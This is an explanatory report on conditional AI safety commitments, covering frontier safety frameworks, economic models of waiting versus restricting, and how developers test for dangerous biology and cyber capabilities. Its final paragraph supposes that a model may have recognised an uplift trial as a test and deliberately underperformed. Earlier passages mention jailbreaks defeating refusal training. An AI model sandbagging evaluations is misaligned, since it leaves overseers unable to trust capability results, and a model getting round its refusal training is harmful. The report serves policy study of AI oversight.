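# If-Then Commitments on AI: Restrictions Triggered by Measured Capabilities

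## What an if-then commitment on AI is

An if-then commitment on AI is a promise or rule, set in advance, that a specific safeguard or restriction will apply once an AI system shows a particular dangerous capability. Systems without that capability are exempt. Several AI companies have published such commitments since 2023, mostly about models that could help people make biological weapons, attack computer networks or automate AI research.

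AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Supporters of if-then commitments hope to escape it by waiting for the evidence but agreeing in advance which restrictions it will trigger. The central question is whether a rule can wait for evidence and still be binding.

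In the standard form of an if-then commitment, a developer commits to having risk mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or even development if it needs more time to implement them. Holden Karnofsky gave this form in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The provision for delay matters most, because without it a developer whose safeguards were running late could release the model anyway and promise to catch up.

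Karnofsky took the term "if-then commitments" from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper urged the major AI companies to publish such commitments as a stopgap until regulation was ready. It proposed that the regulation work in much the same way, with strict requirements that take effect automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows.

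### The parts of the rule

People can observe an AI's capabilities only through test results, so the "if" in a commitment has three parts. The trigger capability is the dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. The indicator is the test or other measurement used to detect it, and the threshold is the result, or the standard of evidence, at which the developer must act. The response, or the "then", might be tighter security, a restricted release or a halt to development. Enforcement is whatever makes the developer carry out the response, including who sees the results, who audits the tests and what happens to a company that ignores them.

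METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the first general statement of the idea, has a slightly different list: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Adding "protections" is useful because it makes the threshold depend on the developer's safeguards. METR treats a capability as too dangerous when it exceeds what current safeguards can contain, so a company can keep building past a given level if it improves its safeguards first.

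Real commitments are sometimes incomplete. Google DeepMind's first framework named its trigger capabilities and described a range of safeguards, but it left the "then" unfinished because, as Karnofsky pointed out, the company would decide case by case which safeguard went with which capability.

### A worked example

Karnofsky's example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. The worry is that a widely available model would supply the expertise to anyone determined enough. His trigger capability is advising a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

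The paper's notes give rough numbers for this. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A "substantial chance" is, for instance, more than 10 percent. Karnofsky does not define "catastrophically damaging" but offers Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference. He does not derive any of these figures, but they affect which models qualify. A weaker model might qualify if the actor had ten times the money, while a 50 percent threshold would require a stronger one.

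Two requirements then apply. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice out of it. It may also store the model only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get round this training with patterns of dialogue called "jailbreaks". Secure storage is needed even for a model that nobody could jailbreak, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the refusal training. Publishing the weights, as developers of open models do, would create the same risk. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding open release above the trigger, but he leaves the matter unsettled because open models also bring large benefits.

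A developer that cannot meet the two requirements should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Taken literally, this is an odd demand, since it could mean deleting a model that was just trained at great expense. In practice, the developer probably has to pause further development when warning signs appear, before the model has the capability.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of the example that the commitment's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria for choosing trigger capabilities. A good trigger capability is connected to a plausible threat, might emerge fairly soon, and is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test. It also poses a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Fraud might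 not meet this last criterion, because banks could strengthen their defences after early incidents, before losses grew that large.

The remaining criterion is that the safeguards should be hard to build. If a quick, easy fix would do, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, and doesn't need a conditional rule. Karnofsky arrived at six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons (advice to novices, and help for state programmes), two concern cyberattacks, and the other two are far cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

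### How developers test for a capability

To find out whether a model is near the trigger, developers and government institutes run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do on a given kind of task. In the weapons example, evaluators would ideally recruit people who fit the description of the actor, give one group the model and the other only search engines and textbooks, and compare how many succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, since it would mean making and releasing weapons, so evaluators use substitutes. They can give participants laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that involve nothing dangerous. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn where novices most need help, then build quick automated tests from the transcripts. They can also ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the most common kind of test when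 Karnofsky wrote.

A model that does badly on an inexpensive test, such as a set of biology questions, is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser. Doing well is much weaker evidence that it would make a good one, because answering questions is far easier than guiding a novice through months of practical work. A model that failed the test might also succeed with different prompting, further training or extra tools. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues conclude that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out, so they want large safety margins, meaning thresholds set well short of the point of danger.

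Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run. The company said it can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but the results do not give it a strong argument that the risk is high either.

### The alternatives

Instead of making an if-then commitment, a government or company that worries about a future capability could restrict AI now, wait and decide later, or resolve never to restrict it. How the four policies differ depends on when the capability arrives.

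| Policy | If the capability comes soon | If it comes late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | Restrictions are already in force | Harmless systems bear the cost for years |
| Wait and decide later | The argument over what to do begins once the danger exists | Little or no cost |
| Never restrict | No protection beyond what developers choose to provide | No cost |
| If-then commitment | Safeguards fall due on an agreed signal, provided the tests catch it | The cost of testing and preparation |

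An if-then commitment seems closest to a policy of waiting and deciding later, since both hold off on restrictions until there is evidence, but it differs in letting companies prepare. A company that knows what it must do when the trigger is reached can forecast when its models will reach it and staff its security teams accordingly. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards.

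The comparison with restricting AI now is more contested. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* presents evaluation-gated scaling, in which a developer may build larger models only if test results permit, as a concrete proposal compared with vague calls for a pause. METR was more careful, revising its 2023 statement within a month after some readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve an immediate pause globally and reliably. METR noted that its own staff had varying opinions on this.

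People who disagree about when an AI capability will arrive can accept the same conditional rule, because each side expects the rule to work well under its own forecast. Those who think the capability is a year away expect strict safeguards within a year, while those who think it is decades away expect little more than some testing. METR aimed its proposal both at people who wanted a moratorium and at people who thought it was too early to worry.

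It also set a condition, in brackets and with an exclamation mark, that the evaluations have to be accurate enough. The whole compromise depends on this condition. When a test result is unclear, the old disagreement returns as a dispute about how to interpret the result and who has to prove what. This is roughly the situation with Anthropic's biology tests now.

### The limits Karnofsky listed

Karnofsky himself described weaknesses in the idea, some of them serious. The first company policies were only about a year old when he wrote, and he warned against assuming that the commitments would be developed enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. People who think the danger is huge and imminent are unlikely to find the rule cautious enough, because nobody can fully rule out that a model has the trigger capability. Others doubt that anyone can usefully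 weigh a technology's drawbacks and benefits ahead of time.

The rule also depends on somebody foreseeing the danger, and the most important risks may be ones nobody has listed. Karnofsky's partial answer is that a safeguard such as strong security for model weights would help against many threats, foreseen or not. The rule also suits only discrete catastrophes that safeguards can prevent. Where damage builds up through many small incidents, he thinks noticing and reacting to them may work better.

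Karnofsky also did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. Even then, the rules might be enforced against responsible developers but not reckless ones.

His interim remedy was an escape clause that lets a developer stop adhering if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. METR's version is stricter. The company must first exhaust the other ways of reducing the risk, then openly tell its staff, board and state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe. Either version makes the promise less binding, because it then depends on the conduct of rivals as well as on the capability of the model. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, has since moved further from strict promises, writing in *Responsible Scaling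 Policy v3* (2026) that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought.

### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped write it and published its own general account of such policies a week later. Anthropic organized the policy into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is the company's pledge to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeds its ability to follow the safety procedures.

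OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes as similar in structure. The framework graded risk from low to critical. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind had its own framework by mid-2024.

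Governments then turned the practice into something like an industry pledge. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework stating when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". The companies promised "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep risks below these thresholds. They would set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. By the end of the summit, 27 nations had also agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment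 to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a frontier safety framework, as these documents are generally called. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

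Not every framework is an if-then commitment in the full sense. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. California has since legally required large developers to have such frameworks, while Anthropic loosened its own commitments in February 2026.

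Developers have already acted on some triggers. In 2025 several applied stronger safeguards to new models because the models had triggered early warning tests or because the developers could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two cases from April 2026 that show how much depends on choosing the right triggers in advance. OpenAI classed its model GPT-5.5 as "High" under its framework and responded with deployment safeguards, a Trusted Access programme and a published report of the results. The model had succeeded in two out of ten attempts at a cyberattack test called TLO. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six out of ten when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities. The result therefore triggered no commitment under that policy, and the company had to decide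 on any precautions at the time.

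## When a conditional rule beats restricting now or waiting

One advantage of Anthropic's late decision about Mythos Preview was that the company knew far more by then than when it wrote its policy. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what such knowledge is worth and when it justifies waiting, mostly for decisions about forests and valleys.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, in separate work, Claude Henry studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a stretch of wilderness. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected benefits of developing the land with those of preserving it and picks the larger. This undervalues preservation if people will soon know more, because they can still develop preserved land later but cannot undo development. The missing amount, called quasi-option value, is the value of being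 able to use later information, and it lasts only until someone takes the irreversible step. Michael Hanemann developed the idea further in 1989.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a government that can keep a forest or clear it for farming. The government knows what the farmland would yield but not what the forest is worth. In the chapter's figures, a government that has waited gets 140 by clearing the forest, whatever the forest turns out to be worth. Keeping it yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be worth little. Waiting gains nothing if no further information is coming, but if the government will learn the forest's value, it can then keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, which it could not do if it had decided at the start.

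People often confuse quasi-option value with a similar idea that investors use, the option value of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Traeger (2013) distinguishes them in *What's the Option?*. Quasi-option value is the benefit of learning for someone who has already postponed the decision. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone at all, compared with the best choice available to someone who must act now or never. Waiting is the right choice if the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive. A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting, because the losses from waiting may exceed the value of the information. By Traeger's rule, a government should take the irreversible step now only if the step's net benefit exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to take the step later with no new information.

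Both sides of the AI debate can use this reasoning, since release and restriction can each be irreversible. An argument for keeping options open is therefore incomplete until someone says which option would be lost sooner. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. A restriction can also do lasting damage, by driving away investment or ending research that nobody restarts. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. The OECD chapter describes the same conflict in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered and the warming that happens while governments wait cannot be reversed.

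Quasi-option value may also be small. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly, such as what the forest is worth to people abroad. For AI, the ordinary values are the chance of danger, the harm it would do and the cost of restrictions.

### A two-period example

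The numbers in this example are invented. A line of AI systems is harmless in period one and has a 20 percent chance of becoming dangerous in period two. Restricting the systems causes a loss of 10 in each period, mainly from missed benefits. An unrestricted dangerous system causes harm of 100, and a timely restriction prevents all of it.

| Policy | Loss if the danger appears (20%) | Loss if it does not (80%) | Expected loss |
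|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict in both periods | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Never restrict | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Restrict in period two without testing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Restrict in period two only if a perfect test finds danger | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Restricting now and never restricting have the same expected loss of 20. Restricting everything in period two lowers it to 10, and a perfect trigger lowers it to 2. The test result is therefore worth 8 to a government that can still act on it, and this value is called the quasi-option value.

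Real triggers miss some dangers and go off for some harmless systems. Call the hit rate s (the chance that the trigger goes off if the system is dangerous), the false-alarm rate f (the chance that it goes off if the system is harmless) and L the share of the harm that occurs before the response takes effect. With p for the chance of danger, c for the cost of restriction and H for the harm, the expected loss is:

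loss = p[s(c + LH) + (1 − s)H] + (1 − p)fc

One possible trigger catches nine in ten dangerous systems, gives a false alarm for one in ten harmless ones, and leads to an immediate response. Its expected loss is 4.6, which is 5.4 lower than the loss from restricting everything in period two. The rule is therefore worth having as long as testing and preparation add less than 5.4 to that loss.

The whole advantage disappears if the hit rate falls to 0.6, which is possible if the tests fail to draw out what a model can do. It also disappears if 30 percent of the harm occurs before the response works, perhaps because the safeguards weren't ready. The expected loss also returns to 10 if the developer or government keeps its promise only about 65 percent of the time, as it might under commercial pressure, and nobody restricts anything when the promise is broken.

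Several moderate failures can together remove almost all of the benefit. If the hit rate is 0.8, a tenth of the harm occurs before the response, and the promise is kept 85 percent of the time, the loss is 9.8.

False alarms matter less in this example because a needless restriction counts as a loss of 10 and a miss as a loss of 100. More than three-quarters of harmless systems could trigger the rule and it would still break even.

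The result also depends on how likely the danger is. The trigger with a loss of 4.6 beats both never restricting and restricting everything in period two when the chance of danger is between about 1.2 and 50 percent. Below that range, false alarms cause more loss than the trigger prevents. Above it, the occasional missed danger causes more loss than restricting every system would.

The example assumes that nothing done in period one limits what is possible in period two. Now suppose that developers would publish their weights in period one, after which no restriction could work. A government that wants to use the test must hold the weights back for a period, which adds a loss of 10, so even a perfect trigger has an expected loss of 12. This is still better than 20. But if the chance of danger were only 5 percent, publishing at once would have an expected loss of 5, and holding back to test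 would have one of 10.5. The test result would still reduce the expected loss by 4.5 for a government that had already waited. This reduction is the quasi-option value, which is positive even though the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero because waiting is the wrong choice.

When developers withhold a model's weights but let people use the model on the developers' own servers, the loss is often much smaller than under a full restriction. Waiting for a test result therefore loses less, which makes a conditional rule worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

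### What the promise adds

A government could run the same tests without promising anything and decide what to do when the results arrive. If it acted at once and without fail, its expected loss would be the same 4.6. The commitment adds no information, so it is useful only if it makes the response faster or more reliable.

Both effects can be large. If a fifth of the harm occurs while the government argues over its response, and the government then acts only 80 percent of the time, the expected loss is 10.6. Restricting everything in period two without testing would lead to a slightly smaller loss.

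Discretion has a benefit too, because officials can overrule a test they have good reason to distrust. If their judgment halved both the misses and the false alarms, the loss would fall from 4.6 to 3.3. That gain would vanish if discretion also reduced the chance that they acted at all from 100 to 92 percent. The case for committing in advance is therefore strongest where officials will face heavy pressure to let the system through, and weaker where the tests are poor and the officials' judgment is good.

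### How regulators learn

The trigger in the example can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Economists who model AI regulation disagree about whether such early warning is realistic, which explains much of their disagreement about policy.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns simply as time passes. In their model, a new technology can spread to every sector of the economy but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly and speed up later.

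In one illustration, the technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology could not abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The chance of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one, and to 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and nearly 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the potential damage grows with its capabilities, while a short delay barely reduces its very large long-run benefits.

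Nobody in this model can speed up the learning. An if-then commitment replaces decades of waiting without a disaster with a test, which would save a great deal of time if the test worked. The model does support leaving most uses unrestricted, as conditional rules do. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when companies ignore part of the damage they cause, a government can improve on having no regulation by barring the technology only from the sectors where it could do the most harm, until the risk has fallen far enough.

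Gans assumes the opposite about learning. In his model, regulators discover harm only when people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. This can justify adopting a technology even when its expected harm at first exceeds its expected benefit. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 per period, has a 35 percent chance of being harmful, and does damage of 4 per period if it is. Using it for one period has an expected loss of 0.4. But full use also reveals whether it is harmful, and there is a 65 percent chance that it is safe and will bring benefits of 1 in the next period. If society values next period's benefits at 90 percent of today's, the expected gain is about 0.59, which outweighs the loss.

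That calculation assumes that society can stop using the technology. If it cannot, an optimistic regulator in Gans's model becomes more cautious, while a pessimistic one may still want some early use to learn from. Evidence can instead arrive without any adoption, which Gans calls "lab learning". Lab learning gives no reason to hurry adoption, and it can be a reason to delay when adoption is irreversible.

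The capability tests in an if-then commitment are a form of lab learning. Gans thinks lab learning works where a product behaves in the world much as it does in the laboratory, and less well where the harm depends on how people react. Mass persuasion therefore seems to be the hardest of Karnofsky's proposed trigger capabilities to judge in a laboratory. Advice on making weapons is better suited to lab tests, and learning about it through use is unacceptable because that could mean waiting for an attack. Gans's argument against delay is weakest for catastrophes of this kind, since he was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he describes as "not unprecedented in recent history".

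### When the company knows more than the regulator

In the models above, the regulator and the company have the same information. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a company develops a technology in irreversible steps and learns more along the way than the regulator does. The company is also more willing to take risks than the regulator, perhaps because other people would bear much of the harm or because it is racing its rivals. The regulator doesn't know what the company is learning, and it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across everything the company might learn.

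The best policy is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive sandbox. The company may develop freely and untaxed until it reaches a hard limit. The regulator moves the limit as its own information changes, regardless of how confident the company has become.

The hard limit protects against a problem Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Each step without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, and it carries on when the regulator would have stopped on the same evidence. As a result, learning a little can lead to worse outcomes than learning nothing. They direct this point at Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience.

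The adaptive sandbox resembles an if-then commitment because both allow freedom below a limit that depends on evidence. But in most frontier safety frameworks, the company runs the tests, interprets them and sets the limit. The company's private confidence can then influence the decision, which the hard limit was meant to prevent.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that the regulator never wants to abandon its rule partway through. The company tolerates more risk than the regulator, so if the company stops early, the regulator can infer that it too would have wanted to stop by then. A government might therefore find such a rule fairly easy to keep, although the model assumes that the government can enforce the limit and leaves out lobbying and elections. The company would like to continue past the limit, so a voluntary promise relies on the party with the most reason to break it.

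### How good the test has to be

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) applies signal detection theory, a statistical method for choosing a cutoff when both kinds of error cause losses, to the problem. The regulator can prohibit the technology (a red light), allow it (green), or wait and monitor (amber). The choice depends on how the expected loss from wrongly prohibiting the technology compares with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If one is far larger than the other, almost no test result would change the decision, so there is no reason to wait for one. Waiting makes sense when the two losses are closer in size.

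That range shrinks as the tests get worse. In the two-period example, a useless test would go off equally often for dangerous and harmless systems. A government would do better to ignore it and restrict everything in period two if the chance of danger were 20 percent, or restrict nothing if it were 5 percent. So if two people both distrust the tests but disagree about the risk, one may want to restrict everything and the other nothing. Kaivanto expects this kind of polarisation wherever the public loses trust in the science.

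With the example's costs, restriction in period two is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent, since it costs 10 to prevent harm of 100. The chance starts at 20 percent, so a government with no test result, or an inconclusive one, should restrict. The test is useful because its result is sometimes reassuring enough to justify lifting the restriction. A government that started from a 5 percent chance should restrict only if the test showed danger.

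Kaivanto doubts that the method can be applied to foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots, because nobody can list all their uses and so nobody can estimate how much harm an error would do. An if-then commitment avoids part of this difficulty by naming a single dangerous capability. The rest remains because restricting a general-purpose model also restricts its many harmless uses, and someone has to estimate the value of those uses.

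### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) applies option value to regulation. Regulators can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know what the problem is. He adds that the United States already has rules that apply to AI in the meantime. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, alongside existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

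In the two-period example, waiting without a trigger is best if the chance of danger is below about 1.2 percent. It can also do well at higher levels of risk if the government notices the danger and responds quickly. Reserve authority is worth little if the government cannot use it in time, and Rinehart says little about how long a response would take. But he writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". Detection requires tests, and someone has to pay for them and decide in advance what to look for, so accepting the need for detection already means accepting the "if" part of an if-then commitment.

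Another argument for waiting is that courts can make companies pay for the harm afterwards. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance, because companies that expect to pay for harm will take the risk into account. His main model concerns moderate harms, no more than twice the value of a single step of innovation. But in the two-period example the harm is ten times the cost of restriction, and a real catastrophe could exceed what any company could pay. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that regulation that depends on knowing the true harm can work only if the technology has spread far enough to reveal it, which may be what the regulation was meant to prevent.

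### The case for building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate very advanced AI later. They write that if governments start building this ability only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have ...". They assume that building the necessary institutions will take years. Bullock (2026) presents the strategy as an alternative both to leaving the industry to regulate itself and to restricting frontier models until developers can prove them safe.

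In the example, capacity that raises the hit rate by ten percentage points saves 1.8, and so does capacity that cuts the share of harm occurring before the response by ten points. Winter and Bullock call the cost of their policies "modest, relative to the potential benefits", in a passage that the newsletter Import AI quotes with approval. The example supports them if the cost is modest, but better tests and faster responses can save at most 8 compared with restricting everything in period two.

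A government that has hired experts and built secure testing facilities can still fail to act on the test results. An if-then commitment is meant to make a response more certain, so it mostly complements this capacity, which improves the tests and speeds up the response. The capacity probably has to come first, because a government that needs years to become able to respond can't keep a commitment to respond within weeks.

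### The case for restricting now

The 2023 open letter that Gans quotes called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety protocols that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The objection to a conditional rule is that a company may keep building until a test triggers a restriction. If the test misses a capability or the restriction comes late, the most capable permitted model already exists and competitors are close behind.

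Restricting in both periods is a poor policy in the two-period example, with an expected loss of 20, but the example assumes that period one is harmless. Supporters of a pause reject that assumption. The letter described the models as "unpredictable", with "emergent capabilities". If so, a danger could appear before anyone had a test for it. If restricting in period one causes a loss of 10 and prevents harm of 100, it is worthwhile once the chance of harm in that period exceeds 10 percent. Anyone who believes that dangerous systems may arrive before a working trigger should favour restricting now, even if they would prefer a conditional rule later.

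A pause could also allow time to improve the tests. Raising the hit rate from 0.6 to 0.9 would save 5.4 in period two, less than the 10 lost by pausing. But the better test would remain useful, and if the same risk arose afresh in later periods, two of them would be enough to make up for that loss.

The strongest argument for restriction is the size of the possible harm. If a catastrophe would do harm of 1,000 instead of 100, a trigger that misses one danger in ten has an expected loss of 22.6, more than twice the loss from restricting everything in period two. Restricting everything has the lower expected loss once the harm exceeds about 370. People who think AI could kill a large part of humanity are therefore consistent in rejecting a conditional rule that others find reasonable.

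A more cautious conditional rule can do better. Suppose the developer sets the threshold so low that the trigger catches 98 percent of dangerous systems but also goes off for 40 percent of harmless ones. With harm of 1,000, the expected loss is about 9.2, slightly less than the loss from restricting everything. If the assumed harm is even larger, the threshold has to be lower, and more harmless systems set off the trigger. The rule then comes close to what the letter's signatories asked for, a restriction that stays in place until the developer can show that its system is safe.

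## Choosing measurements that give early warning

The two-period example assumed a trigger that catches nine dangerous systems in ten. Nobody knows the real figure for any AI test, because measuring it would require a set of models already known to be dangerous. Trigger designers therefore have to compare indicators by how early they give a result, what they cost, and how closely they are tied to the harm. Earlier and cheaper measurements are generally less informative about harm.

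| Indicator | When the result arrives | Cost | Connection to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Almost nothing | Weak |
| Question-and-answer benchmarks | Within days of training | High to build, low to rerun | A low score reassures; a high one is hard to interpret |
| Agent tasks | Days to weeks after training | Moderate | Close for cyberattacks, looser elsewhere |
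| Uplift trials on paper | Weeks after training | Several days of experts' time per person | Fairly close |
| Uplift trials in a laboratory | Months to more than a year | About $2 million | Closest of the tests |
| Rate of AI progress | At release, given earlier scores | Almost nothing | Indirect |
| Real incidents | After something has gone wrong | The damage itself | Direct |

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and developers know it before the model exists. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model do more computation before it answers. A model can therefore improve while its training compute stays the same.

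The software around a model also affects what it can do. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a release) describes a test of how much the model could speed up a piece of code. The model achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard setup and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, so the setup determined whether the model passed that mark. Compute is therefore better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to restrict.

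### Why easy tests can only reassure

The Virology Capabilities Test is a typical quick test. The model gets text and images and must pick every correct statement about them and no incorrect ones. Human experts average 22.1 percent. Anthropic reports 39.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48.3 percent for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic calls most of its tests rule-out tests, meaning that a model that fails one very probably lacks the trigger capability. Passing doesn't show that the model has the capability, because answering questions is only part of the real task. A rule-in test, meant to show that the capability is present, has to be much harder and closer to that task. Even then, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer weigh all the evidence and make the final decision.

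An easy test gives much stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, as in the two-period example, and takes a quiz that 99 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones would pass. Failing lowers the chance of danger to 0.6 percent, while passing raises it only to 29 percent. As AI improves, more harmless models pass too. Once 95 percent of them do, a pass raises the chance from 20 percent to only 21 percent, and hardly any model fails. The test is then saturated, and the developer learns almost nothing by running it again.

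Biology tests have saturated quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 passed three of six short computational biology tasks in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed all six about ten weeks later. Anthropic now calls its automated benchmarks "largely saturated" for its higher biology threshold, which concerns AI help to well-resourced teams and state programmes.

A test can stop ruling out danger long before models get full marks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* counts the Virology Capabilities Test as unsaturated because leading models score only about 52 percent, which leaves room to measure improvement. But that score is already more than twice the expert average, so it is no longer evidence that the models are safe.

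A higher pass mark would help only if someone knew where to set it. Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent on a test of "creative biology" questions, and biology PhDs scored 14 percent on a sample of them. Anthropic expects a model that does badly on these questions to be no help with novel weapons, but says it is unclear what score should cause concern.

Anthropic faced the same problem with its lower threshold, which concerns help to people with basic technical training. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because, given the model's improved scores, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out such help, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous. The two-period example supports that choice, since a government that starts from a 20 percent risk and gets an inconclusive result should restrict.

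Anthropic has become less confident that its models fall below the higher threshold. In June 2026 the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### Trials with experts

When quick tests no longer provide reassurance, developers run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. In Anthropic's main trial for the higher threshold, PhD-level experts spend a few days writing a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders score the protocol, which nobody carries out, and count how many of 18 possible critical failures it contains. Any one of these failures would probably make the protocol unworkable.

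Anthropic registered in advance two results that it would treat as important signals. One was an average score more than twice that of a control group with only the internet, and the other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

| Model used | Average score | Uplift over control group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 1.32 times | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 1.82 times | 8.4 |
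| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | – | 6.6 |

The uplift rose to almost 2, and then users of the next model scored lower, but the figures are too rough to establish a trend or a reversal. Participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Each control group had the same time as the group it was compared with, so the uplift figures are fairer than the raw scores, but the trials still differed.

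The margins are also tiny. An uplift of 1.97 implies that the control group scored about 0.34, so Opus 4.5 missed the signal by about 0.01. The card for Opus 4.6 then lists the Opus 4.5 score as 0.61, a discrepancy roughly six times as large as the miss. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that the samples were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the uplift's approach to 2 and its later fall may both be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial as a test and deliberately underperformed.

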